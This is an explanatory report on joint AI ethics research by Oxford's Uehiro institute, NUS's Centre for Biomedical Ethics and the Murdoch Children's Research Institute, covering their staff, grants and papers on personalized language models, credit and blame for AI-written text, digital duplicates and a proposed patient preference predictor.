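# AI ethics research shared by the Uehiro Oxford Institute, the National University of Singapore and the Murdoch Children's Research Institute

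## How the Oxford, Singapore and Melbourne centres are connected

Julian Savulescu, a moral philosopher who trained as a doctor, holds posts at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, the Centre for Biomedical Ethics (CBmE) at the National University of Singapore (NUS) and the Murdoch Children's Research Institute (MCRI) in Melbourne. All three share an interest in practical ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with how to act in medicine, law, technology and public policy. Since 2023 a group of philosophers and psychologists, most of whose leading members have ties to Oxford or NUS, has published a long series of joint papers on the ethics of artificial intelligence, many of them co-written by Savulescu. Much of this work concerns AI systems trained on one person's writings or records. Such a system might draft a scholar's next article or estimate which treatment an unconscious patient would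 have chosen.

Oxford and NUS run a joint centre and exchange staff. MCRI shares a professor, a funder and some genetics projects with them, but hardly any AI research.

### The institutions and Savulescu's posts

The oldest link is funding from Japan's Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2024-25*, Oxford and the Foundation began talking in the late 1990s, and the Foundation decided to fund a professorship of practical ethics. Savulescu took up that chair in 2002. He then persuaded the Foundation to support the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which he founded in 2003 and directed until 2022, when the philosopher Roger Crisp succeeded him. According to the centre's *Annual Report 2023-24*, the Foundation's chairman and Oxford's vice-chancellor signed a larger gift agreement in Tokyo in February 2024. The centre became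 the Uehiro Oxford Institute on 1 October 2024. It now has a permanent endowment and is part of Oxford's Humanities Division, outside the philosophy faculty where it began.

CBmE belongs to the NUS medical school, and Savulescu has headed it since August 2022. MCRI is a child health institute with its own biomedical ethics group. According to MCRI's *Biomedical Ethics research*, the group studies how AI in medical care, genomic sequencing, emerging therapies and infectious diseases affect children. Savulescu's ties to Melbourne are older than his ties to Oxford. He earned his medical degree and doctorate at Monash University and ran an ethics programme at MCRI from 2001 to 2004. Since July 2017 he has been a visiting professorial fellow at MCRI and a visiting professor at Melbourne Law School.

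Julian Savulescu kept his Oxford chair, at a fifth of full time, when he moved to Singapore in 2022. His curriculum vitae of September 2025, NUS's *Professor Julian Savulescu*, lists the chair from 2002 to the present, "from August 2022 at 20%". The staff list in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) also has him at 20%. Some biographies give the impression that he gave up the chair when he moved. EBR Network's *Julian Savulescu*, for instance, places it in the period "before moving to NUS in 2022".

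EBR Network says Savulescu directs the biomedical ethics research group in Melbourne, while the Murdoch Children's Research Institute (MCRI) lists Christopher Gyngell as team leader and contact. Both may be right, since MCRI has group leaders as well as team leaders. But Gyngell's involvement is the better guide to whether MCRI's own staff take part in a project.

### The staff who link the centres

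Brian Earp, a philosopher and psychologist with a doctorate from Yale, is the main link between the centres on AI. Earp was a research fellow at Oxford until October 2024, then moved to NUS as an associate professor while keeping a tie to Oxford. NUS describes Earp as a research associate of the Uehiro Oxford Institute, and Earp uses the title "Research Affiliate" on a personal website. Earp is also one of three editors-in-chief of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which Savulescu edited for more than ten years and which has published some of the group's papers on AI.

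Sebastian Porsdam Mann, the first author of several of the best-known papers, works at neither centre. EARP Lab, Earp's research group in Singapore, lists him as an assistant professor at a University of Copenhagen centre for the law of bioscience innovation. He has held a postdoctoral post at Oxford and was studying there for a second doctorate, in human rights law. *Ground rules for ethical AI use needed to be successful innovation hub* (Savulescu, Earp and Porsdam Mann, 2024), written for readers in Singapore, lists Savulescu and Earp as CBmE staff and Porsdam Mann as a visiting research fellow at Oxford.

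Dominic Wilkinson, the Oxford institute's deputy director, holds a visiting professorship at NUS. He and Savulescu have used it to build a programme in the ethics of children's medicine. The programme has included a workshop for intensive care staff in May 2023, a conference for Asian paediatricians that October, and monthly case discussions in a Singapore intensive care unit. None of this is AI research, but Wilkinson also co-wrote the group's proposal for an AI tool that predicts patients' treatment choices.

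Junior researchers have moved in both directions between Oxford and Singapore. Maryam Khan managed Oxford's moral psychology lab and worked as a research assistant on a European project about awareness in machines, then left for a doctorate at NUS. Faisal Feroz completed a first degree at Oxford, managed Earp's lab in Singapore, and then returned to Oxford for a doctorate in experimental psychology, with food technology as one of its applications.

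There is no comparable movement to or from Melbourne. Gyngell is connected through a long writing partnership with Savulescu, mostly on genetics. In 2021 they and Oxford's Guy Kahane published a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice (CREP), which reaches a policy by adjusting public moral judgments and ethical theories to fit each other. CREP later became the basis of the largest Singapore grant.

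Oxford and NUS also have a formal joint body, the Oxford-NUS Centre for Neuroethics and Society. They set it up in 2024 inside Oxford's psychiatry department, with Earp as its leader and the Uehiro institute and CBmE as collaborators. Neuroethics covers the moral questions that brain science raises. AI was one of the centre's many subjects, along with social media, psychedelic drugs, mental health and the environment, and its first prominent programme was a hub for the ethics of psychedelics. AI has since become more important there. The programme for *Neuroethics Asia 2026*, an NUS conference in Singapore, lists the centre as the "Oxford–NUS Centre for Neuroethics, AI & Society", although NUS had used the old name when it invited abstracts for the same event.

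Most of the day-to-day research on AI seems to happen in CBmE's EARP Lab (Experimental Bioethics, Artificial Intelligence, and Relational Moral Psychology). Experimental bioethics means running psychological studies to find out how people judge moral questions in medicine, and then asking how much those findings should count in ethical argument. The lab lists 21 people. Eight are research fellows at NUS, four of whom work at least partly on AI. Other members have posts in Granada, Kraków, Copenhagen, Xi'an and Hangzhou. Feroz is at Oxford, and nobody on the list has a post at MCRI.

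### Who pays for the work

Five grants are relevant to these connections. The sums and dates for Earp's grants come from the list on his NUS staff page. NUS's separate descriptions of two projects that Savulescu leads, *CREPSING* and *Developing a trust governance framework for AI in Emergency Healthcare*, give figures that differ from those on the list.

| Grant | Holder | Funder | Sum | Dates | AI research? |
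|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPSING | NUS: Savulescu leads, Earp is a co-investigator | Singapore's Ministry of Education, through its social science research programme | S$3,254,342 or S$3,869,983 | 2024–27 or November 2024 to October 2029 | No, mainly genomics |
| AI in emergency care | NUS: Savulescu leads, Earp is a co-investigator | AI Singapore, a national research programme | S$599,950 or S$339,137 | March 2024 to February 2027 | Yes |
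| Norms for human–AI relationships | Earp | Google DeepMind | US$60,000 | 2024–26 | Yes |
| CAVAA, Oxford part | Oxford: Earp led until the move to NUS | European Innovation Council | £268,489 | 2023–24 for Earp's share | Yes |
| ANTITHESES | Oxford, with other centres | Wellcome, a British health research charity | £5,548,400 | 2025–30 | In part |

For CREPSING (the CREP method, applied "in Singapore"), the project description gives a sum about 19% larger than the one on Earp's page and an end date two years later. A revised or extended award could explain both differences. For the emergency care project, the project description gives a little over half the sum on Earp's page, for the same period. The lower figure could be one institution's share, since two other Singapore institutions supply co-investigators. NUS explains neither discrepancy, so it is safest to quote both sets of figures.

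CREPSING is by far the larger of the two Singapore grants, but it does not count as AI funding. Its three test cases are Singapore's national precision medicine strategy, an institute for precision medicine, and a project on predicting heart disease from genetic and environmental risks. It is the only one of the five grants with a named MCRI participant. NUS lists Gyngell as one of fifteen collaborators from Singapore, Sydney, New Zealand and Melbourne.

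The emergency care grant funds AI ethics research on trust in systems that help doctors make life-and-death decisions. Its co-investigators come from NUS, the Duke-NUS medical school and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The outside collaborators include Angela Ballantyne at the University of Otago and Cameron Stewart at the University of Sydney. NUS lists nobody on the grant under Oxford or MCRI. Earp still had the Oxford fellowship when the grant began, but NUS lists him without an outside affiliation.

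Google DeepMind's grant is far smaller than the others. It funds research on the expectations people bring to different kinds of relationship with an AI system, the subject on which the group has been most active lately. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind was also one of Earp's 61 co-authors on *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025).

CAVAA, short for Counterfactual Assessment and Valuation for Awareness Architecture, is a European project on awareness in machines. Oxford's part includes studies of how people judge whether an AI system is conscious, and what those judgments imply for privacy and AI design. The grant paid a fifth of Earp's Oxford salary, and the work stayed in Oxford when he left. Christopher Register, a philosopher of mind, held the Oxford post until August 2025. His successor is Cristina Voinea, who has written with Earp and Savulescu on AI imitations of particular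 people.

ANTITHESES is the closest thing to a grant shared by Oxford and Singapore. It is a platform for research on deep disagreements about values in medicine, which Wellcome awarded to a consortium of centres. Sources describe Savulescu's role in it differently. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics called him "the NUS Principal Investigator", the Uehiro Oxford Institute dropped the "NUS" a year later, and his own CV lists him as "Co-PI". The reported total also varies, with NUS's 2026 conference programme giving £4.5 million for what appears to be the same platform. Some of the money funds work on AI. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Ilina Singh*, the platform's work on collective decision-making covers brain–computer interfaces and "novel AI technologies". The projects that the Oxford institute has highlighted are on other topics. For example, researchers at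 Oxford, Exeter and NUS built an online game that collects people's views on choosing embryos by genetic test.

No two of the centres jointly hold or fund any of the three grants wholly devoted to AI. NUS holds the emergency care grant, Oxford holds its part of CAVAA, and the DeepMind grant belongs to Earp. The centres share people, and when a person moves, the grant may or may not follow. A joint paper by an Oxford and a Singapore author is therefore not evidence that both institutions paid for it.

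Melbourne's financial link to Oxford is the Uehiro Foundation, which supports MCRI's ethics group as well as the Oxford institute, and runs a programme with the MCRI group for young Japanese scholars. Only one grant on record names both Savulescu and Gyngell as award-holders, and they shared it with two geneticists at the University of Queensland. It provided $200,000 for modelling the effects of genetic selection and editing on future generations, and came from a fund that Oxford associates with the investor Jaan Tallinn.

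Oxford also has AI projects with no listed partner in Singapore or Melbourne. One examines how AI and genetic tests let insurers set a price for each person. Another, led by an investigator in Copenhagen, concerns an algorithm that estimates the risk of depression.

### Joint events and joint papers

The centres' joint conferences have been about genetics. Oxford and NUS held a meeting on cell and gene therapy in Singapore on 29 and 30 June 2023. Its title included "Uehiro-Carnegie-Oxford-NUS", which also names the Uehiro Foundation and the Carnegie Council. A "Uehiro-MCRI-Oxford" conference on 24 September 2024 is the clearest case of Melbourne appearing as an institution in its own right. It covered polygenic risk scores and their use in reproduction. These scores add up the small effects of many genes to estimate a person's chance of a disease or trait.

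Oxford's AI workshops have had other partners. Register won £6,640 from an Oxford fund for a meeting on AI, privacy and alignment (getting AI systems to act on the right values) in May 2025. The planned guests were from Google DeepMind, Sheffield, Cambridge, the Sorbonne, Uppsala and several Oxford departments. In November 2025 Crisp and his colleague Hazem Zohny hosted an AI ethics workshop with Akita International University in Japan, where Zohny asked whether AI can reliably carry out a standard method of moral philosophy.

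Neither the Neuroethics Asia programme nor the events that Oxford highlights in its annual reports include an AI workshop run jointly by any two of the three centres. CBmE scheduled Neuroethics Asia for 6 and 7 November 2026, with the Oxford–NUS centre as a partner. From Oxford, Singh was to give the opening keynote, and David Lyreskog of the psychiatry department sat on the organising committee. None of the six workshops had AI in its title, and AI was named in only one short talk, on data from brain injuries. NUS listed no speaker from MCRI.

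The AI collaboration is visible in the papers, but Melbourne is hard to find there too. Earp and Madeline Reinecke are corresponding authors on a paper about what people expect of AI systems in social roles. Its printed affiliations are Oxford, City University in London, Copenhagen and NUS. Reinecke's post is shared between the Uehiro institute and Oxford's psychiatry department, so the paper connects both of the collaboration's Oxford hosts to Singapore. A paper on relational norms by Earp and colleagues has a much longer author list, which includes Feroz, listed under CBmE, and people from Kent, Utrecht, Hagen, Hong Kong and many other places. Its corresponding authors are at NUS.

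Savulescu co-wrote the group's main papers on AI writing tools, on credit and blame for AI-generated text, and on predicting patients' choices. Gyngell co-wrote none of them. Names alone don't show where everyone worked at the time, and a more junior MCRI researcher could be among the fourteen names on the 2023 paper on credit and blame. Still, the firm connection between MCRI and these papers is Savulescu's visiting fellowship.

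Savulescu co-wrote seven of the ten publications that the Murdoch Children's Research Institute features for its ethics group. One of the ten is about AI, a 2024 article by Simon Coghlan, Gyngell and Danya Vears on AI in genetic medicine before birth and in childhood. Savulescu did not co-write that article, and it came from outside the Oxford–Singapore partnership.

### Language models and fine-tuning

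Most of the AI systems in the joint papers are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. During training, the model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats.

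Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as one scholar's papers. This changes the model's parameters, so it affects everything the model writes afterwards. Pasting the same papers into a request does not change the parameters, so the papers influence only the answers the model gives while they are still in its input.

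## Language models trained on one person's writing

### AUTOGEN

The group first tried personalized language models on its own publications. In *AUTOGEN* (short for "AI Unique Tailored Output GENerator"), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on papers that three of them had already published. They made one model each from the papers of Porsdam Mann, Earp and Savulescu, and a fourth from all three sets together.

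The researchers tested each model by giving it the title and abstract of a real or hypothetical paper and having it draft an introduction. They compared the drafts with ordinary GPT-3's output on format, style, overall quality and new ideas. The fine-tuned models were less consistent than ordinary GPT-3, but many of their drafts were better.

The authors judged the drafts informally, and three of them were judging imitations of their own writing. People are good at recognising their own style but are not neutral judges of it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) says that training on a researcher's own work has been shown to beat untrained models, a stronger claim than the AUTOGEN results can support. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, the group's later paper on predicting patients' choices, says more cautiously that the model "appeared to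 adapt" to the three scholars' style, arguments and reasons.

The models made factual errors, and their drafts got worse as they got longer. They did best on topics close to those of the training papers, and were weak at finding original connections between ideas and at handling requests that departed from the title-and-abstract format. The group then rebuilt AUTOGEN on GPT-3.5. In their reply to critics, *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* (2024), they reported that the new models stayed coherent for longer and handled a wider range of requests, but showed no other large gains.

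AUTOGEN is now best read as an early proof of principle, and the technical results of 2023 are mostly of historical interest, because general models can pick up a scholar's style from samples in the request, without fine-tuning. The software described in *Towards a transparent and reproducible AI-assisted research paper writing* (2025) uses passages from its author's doctoral dissertation this way, and it works with several commercial models. *Large Language Models in Surgery* (2026) describes an earlier test in which researchers gave ChatGPT a senior surgeon's old abstracts, three papers on the topic and the analysed data from a new study. Experienced surgeons, judging blind, could not reliably tell ChatGPT's abstracts from those of trainees and senior surgeons, and scored them about equally. The ethical questions have become more pressing, since anyone with a few old papers can now get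 results that once required a custom model.

### Benefits, risks and the strongest objection

Porsdam Mann and colleagues hoped that personalized models would make scholars more productive, preserve writing styles and cultural traditions, and help groups reach consensus. They also thought such models could help academics whose health or age makes writing difficult. They list risks including plagiarism, fraud, breaches of privacy and copyright, and less varied writing. Another risk is that established scholars would gain the most, because they have more papers to train on.

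The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the paper with a set of commentaries. Hazem Zohny responded to the worry about established scholars by suggesting that junior scholars could train models on their seniors' work. The group accepted a version of this idea for people whose disabilities had kept them from publishing much. Such a person could start with an adviser's papers, with permission, and add their own as they wrote them.

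David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini worried that scholars would use AUTOGEN to repackage old ideas, and that it would repeat the biases in its training papers. The group replied that people should treat the output as a draft, check it and rework it, a process they call co-creation. This is a good answer to factual errors but a weaker one to bias, because the person checking the draft has the same blind spots the model learned. The group also suggested using language models to look for biases, which at least adds a check that differs from the scholar's own.

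Another objection, made by Ostertag in *Meaning by Courtesy* (2023), is that generated text has no real content because nobody intended to communicate anything by it. The group pointed out that a text can have a literal meaning regardless of anyone's intention, and that courts interpret treaties partly by context and later practice. Their main reply was that an editor who checks a text and endorses it supplies the missing intention. If so, the objection still applies to text that nobody checks.

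Sven Nyholm's objection is harder to answer because it assumes that the model works perfectly. Nyholm, a philosopher who has also written with the group, argued that a fully competent AUTOGEN would be more like a co-author than an enhancement of its user. When other philosophers write in the style of Saul Kripke, they do not improve Kripke's work. Nyholm also imagines a scholar who becomes too ill to write and secretly relies on an AUTOGEN for everything. If other people kept running the model after the scholar's death, its papers would hardly count as enhanced work by the scholar, and Nyholm asks why they should count while the scholar is alive.

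The group replied that laboratory heads already put their names on work that junior colleagues produce from their ideas, and that Renaissance painters took credit for what their workshops made. An AUTOGEN is also not conscious, so nobody is cheated when its user takes the credit. They think healthy scholars should get credit in proportion to how much they contribute to the new text. They would be more generous to scholars with impairments, out of fairness.

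This concedes a good deal. If credit depends on what the scholar adds now, having trained the model on their own papers earns them little credit by itself. The user also doesn't earn credit just because nobody else has a claim to it, so there may be a useful paper for which no one deserves much credit.

### The credit–blame asymmetry

The group had already described that possibility in May 2023. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argued that people who use AI to write can lose credit for good results while keeping the blame for bad ones. The argument runs roughly as follows:

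1. People can deserve blame for harm they did not intend. It is enough that they were reckless or negligent.
2. To deserve credit for a good result, people must put in effort, show talent or make some sacrifice.
3. Language models let people produce good text with little effort or skill.
4. Language models cannot assess the quality of the information they use, so it is careless to publish their text unchecked.
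5. Therefore someone who publishes such text deserves less credit if it does good, but no less blame if it does harm.

Suppose a researcher asks a language model for a review of treatments for a rare disease, skims the result and submits it to a journal. The researcher deserves little credit if the review is accurate and doctors find it useful, but is to blame for not checking it if it gives a dose ten times too high and a patient is harmed. The researcher behaved the same way in both cases, so the argument works here.

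Now suppose the researcher spends three weeks checking every dose against the original trials and rewriting the weak parts. The researcher then deserves real credit for that work if the review turns out well, and little blame if it repeats an error hidden in the trials themselves, because the researcher was not negligent. The asymmetry mostly disappears, even though the researcher used AI in both versions. Careless use produces the asymmetry, so "entails" in the paper's title is too strong.

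Careless use may be common, though, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that it could lead to "achievement gaps" at work, where no human can claim good results as an achievement. If employees mainly supervise AI systems, they could be held responsible for every failure and have few chances to excel.

### A test in four countries

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested whether people actually judge this way. They questioned 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore between July and September 2023. The samples matched each country's population by age and gender.

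Each participant read one short story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. In one version, Robin uses a standard language model such as ChatGPT. In another, Robin uses a model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. In the control version, Robin writes the post by hand with information from the internet. The post turns out to be either helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

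The researchers preregistered their predictions that Robin would get more credit with the personalized model than with the standard one, and about the same blame with either.

The table gives the differences in points. The figures in brackets are Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

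| Country | Participants | Credit: personalized vs standard | Credit: standard vs no AI | Credit: personalized vs no AI | Blame: personalized vs standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 448 | +14.3 (0.58)* | −18.5 (0.74)* | −4.2 (0.17) | +1.8 (0.11) |
| United States | 463 | +17.6 (0.68)* | −24.7 (0.96)* | −7.2 (0.28) | −2.7 (0.16) |
| China | 603 | +5.1 (0.26) | −11.8 (0.59)* | −6.7 (0.34) | +5.3 (0.34)* |
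| Singapore | 288 | +17.6 (0.68)* | No data | No data | +3.7 (0.18) |

Personalization restored most of the lost credit in Britain and the United States. Earp and colleagues say that Robin got about as much credit with the personalized model as for writing by hand. The ratings were still four and seven points lower, and with roughly 75 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real gap of that size. In China, the personalized model fell between the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either. Whether personalization restored credit in Singapore is unknown, because a programming error showed the control group information about language models and the researchers had to discard that group's answers.

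Blame varied largely as predicted. The two kinds of model differed significantly only in China, and that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' experience with language models, interest in technology and worries about AI replacing people.

Unexpectedly, British participants blamed Robin 11 points more for using the standard model than for writing by hand, and 13 points more for using the personalized one. American and Chinese participants showed no significant difference. The paper suggests that people may trace a personalized model's bad output to flaws in the user's earlier work. That could explain the Chinese result, but not why British participants blamed Robin almost as much for using ChatGPT.

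Overall, the study supports the asymmetry as a description of how people judge. In all three countries with a control group, participants gave Robin less credit when Robin used a standard model, but using AI did not significantly reduce blame in any of them. Participants also gave more blame for bad posts than credit for good ones in every condition, but Earp and colleagues gave this little weight because they measured credit and blame on different scales.

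The results fit less well with the group's view that credit should follow a person's contribution to the new text. Robin did no serious editing in any version of the story, yet many participants gave Robin a lot of credit when Robin used the personalized model. Their comments suggest they were counting Robin's earlier work. One British man said Robin can take a lot of credit "if it's Robin's work that the AI was trained on". Nyholm would say they are crediting Robin for something a copy did. The study doesn't show how people would judge a scholar who pastes old papers into a request, which is now the easier way to personalize a model.

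### Conditions for using AI in scholarly writing

The asymmetry gives authors a reason to hide their use of AI, since they may lose credit by admitting it and doing so will not protect them from blame. The 2023 paper therefore called on journals to require disclosure. Authors would say whether, how and why they had used a language model, and attach their prompts and the generated text as an appendix. They would not need to disclose using a model to suggest a title or shorten a few sentences. Following this rule, the paper disclosed that ChatGPT had produced a brainstorming document for it. It also opposed listing a language model as an author, because a model cannot take responsibility for the work's accuracy.

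In *Guidelines for ethical use and acknowledgement of large language models in academic writing* (2024), Porsdam Mann, Earp, Savulescu and others set three conditions for using these models. Humans must check the text and vouch for its accuracy and integrity. Human authors must contribute substantially to the work. They must also acknowledge their use of the model, and the paper supplies a template for doing so.

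Some authors now write statements of this kind. *Post-Retail Application of Chitosan Coating and UV-C Irradiation* (2026), a food science paper about strawberries, names the versions of Anthropic's Claude that its authors used. It says that Claude helped them find literature, check citations, draft some sections and edit, and that they reviewed everything and take full responsibility. A journal can easily require such a statement, but it has much more trouble finding out whether the authors did the checking that protects readers.

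Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), who include Savulescu and Earp, have since applied similar ideas to the committees that approve research on human subjects. They propose building language models specifically for these committees, to make reviews faster and better while people still make the critical decisions. They worry that members would rely too much on the models, and they call for pilot studies to test the idea.

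### Digital duplicates

A digital duplicate is an AI system that imitates a person more broadly than AUTOGEN, which imitates only their scholarly writing. In one early example, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The model gave convincingly Dennett-like answers to questions that were not in its training data. Members of the group have proposed similar systems to help people understand their own values and to predict what patients would choose. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) compares the medical version to a "digital psychological twin".

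John Danaher and Nyholm argued in 2024 that duplicates would make people less scarce, letting them do more good. A popular teacher can meet only a few students a week, but a duplicate could advise thousands. Cristina Voinea, Porsdam Mann, Register, Savulescu and Earp replied in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (2024) that this argument overlooks how scarcity helps make relationships valuable. People have time for only a few close relationships, and a friend's attention is valuable partly because the friend could have given it to someone else. If a duplicate can offer the same conversation to anyone at any hour, some relationships may be worth less.

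One objection is that a duplicate does not make the friend's own attention any less scarce. People might value that attention more once imitations are easy to get, much as they still pay to hear live music. The argument of Voinea and colleagues is more convincing when people cannot tell whether they are talking to the friend or the duplicate. Even if the friend wrote a warm message, a recipient who suspects that a duplicate wrote it has lost something.

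Samuel Iglesias, Earp, Voinea, Savulescu and others ask in *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2025) whether a duplicate could give people some of what they want from a longer life. They accept that on the leading philosophical accounts of personal identity, a duplicate would probably not be the same person living on. But people want a longer life for reasons such as finishing their projects and being there for their families, and a duplicate might achieve some of these aims. The authors also consider relational accounts, on which being a person depends partly on one's ties to others, so a duplicate that kept up those ties might extend the person in that limited sense.

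The commentaries on AUTOGEN had already raised a version of this question. John McMillan imagined that the writer Jorge Luis Borges had trained a language model and was happy for it to keep writing after his death. McMillan thought the new stories might count as Borges's own, whereas Nyholm's example of the dead scholar supports the opposite view.

The obvious objection to Iglesias and colleagues is that a duplicate does not extend the life of the person who wanted to live longer. A duplicate can talk to a grandchild, but the person who hoped to see that grandchild grow up still does not see it. The argument is stronger for wishes that do not depend on being there. A grandmother who mainly wants her grandchild to have good advice could get some of what she wants from a duplicate. But the advice would come from a model of who she was when the data ended, and she might have changed her mind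 had she lived.

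## AI in consent, decisions for incapacitated patients, and emergency care

### Guessing what a patient would have chosen

When patients can no longer decide about their own treatment, a relative usually decides for them. In many places the relative is supposed to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into the question of what the patient would have chosen in the present circumstances if still able to choose, and the moral claim that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. Relatives "are not supposed to choose what they want", David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told the medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck.

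Relatives are not very good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. Researchers test them by asking people who can still decide which treatments they would accept in hypothetical illnesses, then asking their relatives to guess the answers. A 2006 review of such studies, which Wendler co-wrote, found that relatives guessed right about 68% of the time. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), the paper that introduced P4, puts their accuracy "only slightly" above chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, and later says it seems to "hover around chance". That understates their accuracy, since chance on a yes-or-no question is 50%. To improve on relatives, a new tool has to beat 68%.

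*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Deciding for a patient is also hard on relatives, who often feel solely responsible for a life-or-death choice. An advance directive, in which people record their wishes beforehand, would spare relatives some of this burden. But most people never write one, and many directives do not cover the situation that arises.

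### From population data to P4

An earlier proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor (PPP), would use statistics about other people. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea dates to 2007, and Wendler and Annette Rid worked it out in detail in 2014. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about their age, religion, education, health, values and preferences in various medical scenarios, and a statistical model would find patterns in the answers. If most young women of a certain background said they would refuse long-term tube feeding, the tool would predict that an unconscious young woman of that background would refuse it too.

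Critics replied that accurate prediction is not enough to respect a patient's autonomy, because the prediction would come from strangers' choices and might have nothing to do with the patient's own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and others, now including Rid and Wendler, designed the personalized version, P4, largely to answer this criticism.

P4 would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about one patient, the technique the group had used for AUTOGEN. The material could include emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. Better still, patients could answer questions about treatment while they are well, or play games that make them trade one value against another. Relatives could add what they know. The developers could also start from a model trained on population surveys, which would combine P4 with the PPP.

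Some of this material is more relevant than the rest, so developers could train the model on a treatment questionnaire several times and on a shopping history only once, to give the questionnaire more influence.

The finished model would estimate which treatment the patient would choose, how they would want the decision made (for instance, how much say their family should have), and how strong and certain those preferences were. Relatives with legal authority would decide whether to use P4 and how much weight to give it, unless the patient had left instructions.

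The 2024 paper illustrates the problem with S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stops. Doctors resuscitate her, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by tube feeding. She left no advance directive. In the paper, her husband and parents disagree about what she would want. Suppose instead that they all think she would want tube feeding stopped, but P4 estimates a 75% chance that she would want it continued.

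Under the P4 proposal, the family still makes the decision, but they should first ask what the estimate is based on. Suppose it is based on an email in which S said she would want every chance to recover. If the email is six years old and S told her husband something different last winter, he has good reason to set the prediction aside. If nobody in the family can remember her ever discussing the subject, they should take the prediction more seriously and ask whether they have been judging by what they can bear to watch.

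They shouldn't let P4 settle the matter just because it is slightly more accurate on average. Suppose that families are right 68% of the time, P4 is right 70% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. Only P4 will be right in 22.4% of cases (0.70 × 0.32), and only the family in 20.4% (0.68 × 0.30). So when P4 and the family disagree, P4 is right only about 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. When they agree, they are right about 83% of the time. A P4 this accurate would therefore be more useful for reassuring families than for correcting them.

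### What researchers have tested

Nobody has yet tested P4 itself. In April 2026 its developers wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they were still working on a prototype. They rely instead on studies of related tools.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke, Jox and colleagues, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to try to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers built one model from demographic data, another from data that hospitals would probably have on record, and a third from richer information about the person's preferences. To check accuracy, they split the sample into five parts and repeatedly trained on four and tested on the fifth. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants'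 partners.

This is evidence that a computer can match or beat relatives at predicting a person's answer to one question. But the models learned from survey answers, not from anyone's writings, and even the purely demographic model beat the partners, so the result supports the old PPP at least as much as P4. The 70.6% accuracy is also less impressive if people's answers were unevenly split. If two-thirds wanted resuscitation, a tool that predicted that answer for everybody would be right 67% of the time.

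In a study from Stanford and Google DeepMind, language models used two-hour interviews with 1,052 people to predict their answers to a general social survey. The models matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The P4 team treats this ratio as plain accuracy when it says that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most relatives manage. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, the models' accuracy is 68%, which is also the figure for relatives.

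Other researchers have asked GPT-4 to predict choices between treatments. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used 50 synthetic cancer patients, and *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* used 605 synthetic patients choosing between donor kidneys. In both, the researchers gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices and had it predict others. They generated the kidney patients from a statistical model of real people's answers. Such patients are tidier than real ones, so even a high score wouldn't show how well GPT-4 would predict the choices of someone like S.

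### The objections to P4

In the cases P4 is meant for, nobody can check its answer with the patient, and illness may have changed even those who recover. The P4 team replies that relatives' judgments are equally hard to check, and that researchers can compare both with what people say about hypothetical cases or what they choose shortly before losing capacity.

That would be a fair comparison, but it may not measure what the team wants P4 to predict. Replying to another critic, Schwan, they say P4 should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led the patient to choose something else. Their example is a patient who would refuse an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. The proposed tests record what people say they would choose, so they would count P4 as wrong when it correctly discounted such a fear. P4's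 developers could also use this reasoning to excuse a prediction that went against a considered refusal.

A second problem is that most people write little about medical treatment in their emails and posts. Marchegiani (2026) turns this into a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. Suppose Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash, recently messaged a friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and dependent on a machine. Her family would do better to read that message, with its date and context, than a model's version of it. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, P4 will still produce an answer, but from patterns in other people's writing, which brings back the PPP's problem in a form that is harder to notice.

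Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find and quote Alice's relevant statements on both sides. This would be especially useful if she had changed her mind. If she had defended her church's teaching on life support for years and recently begun to doubt it, a fine-tuned model would tend to repeat the older view because it appears more often in the data.

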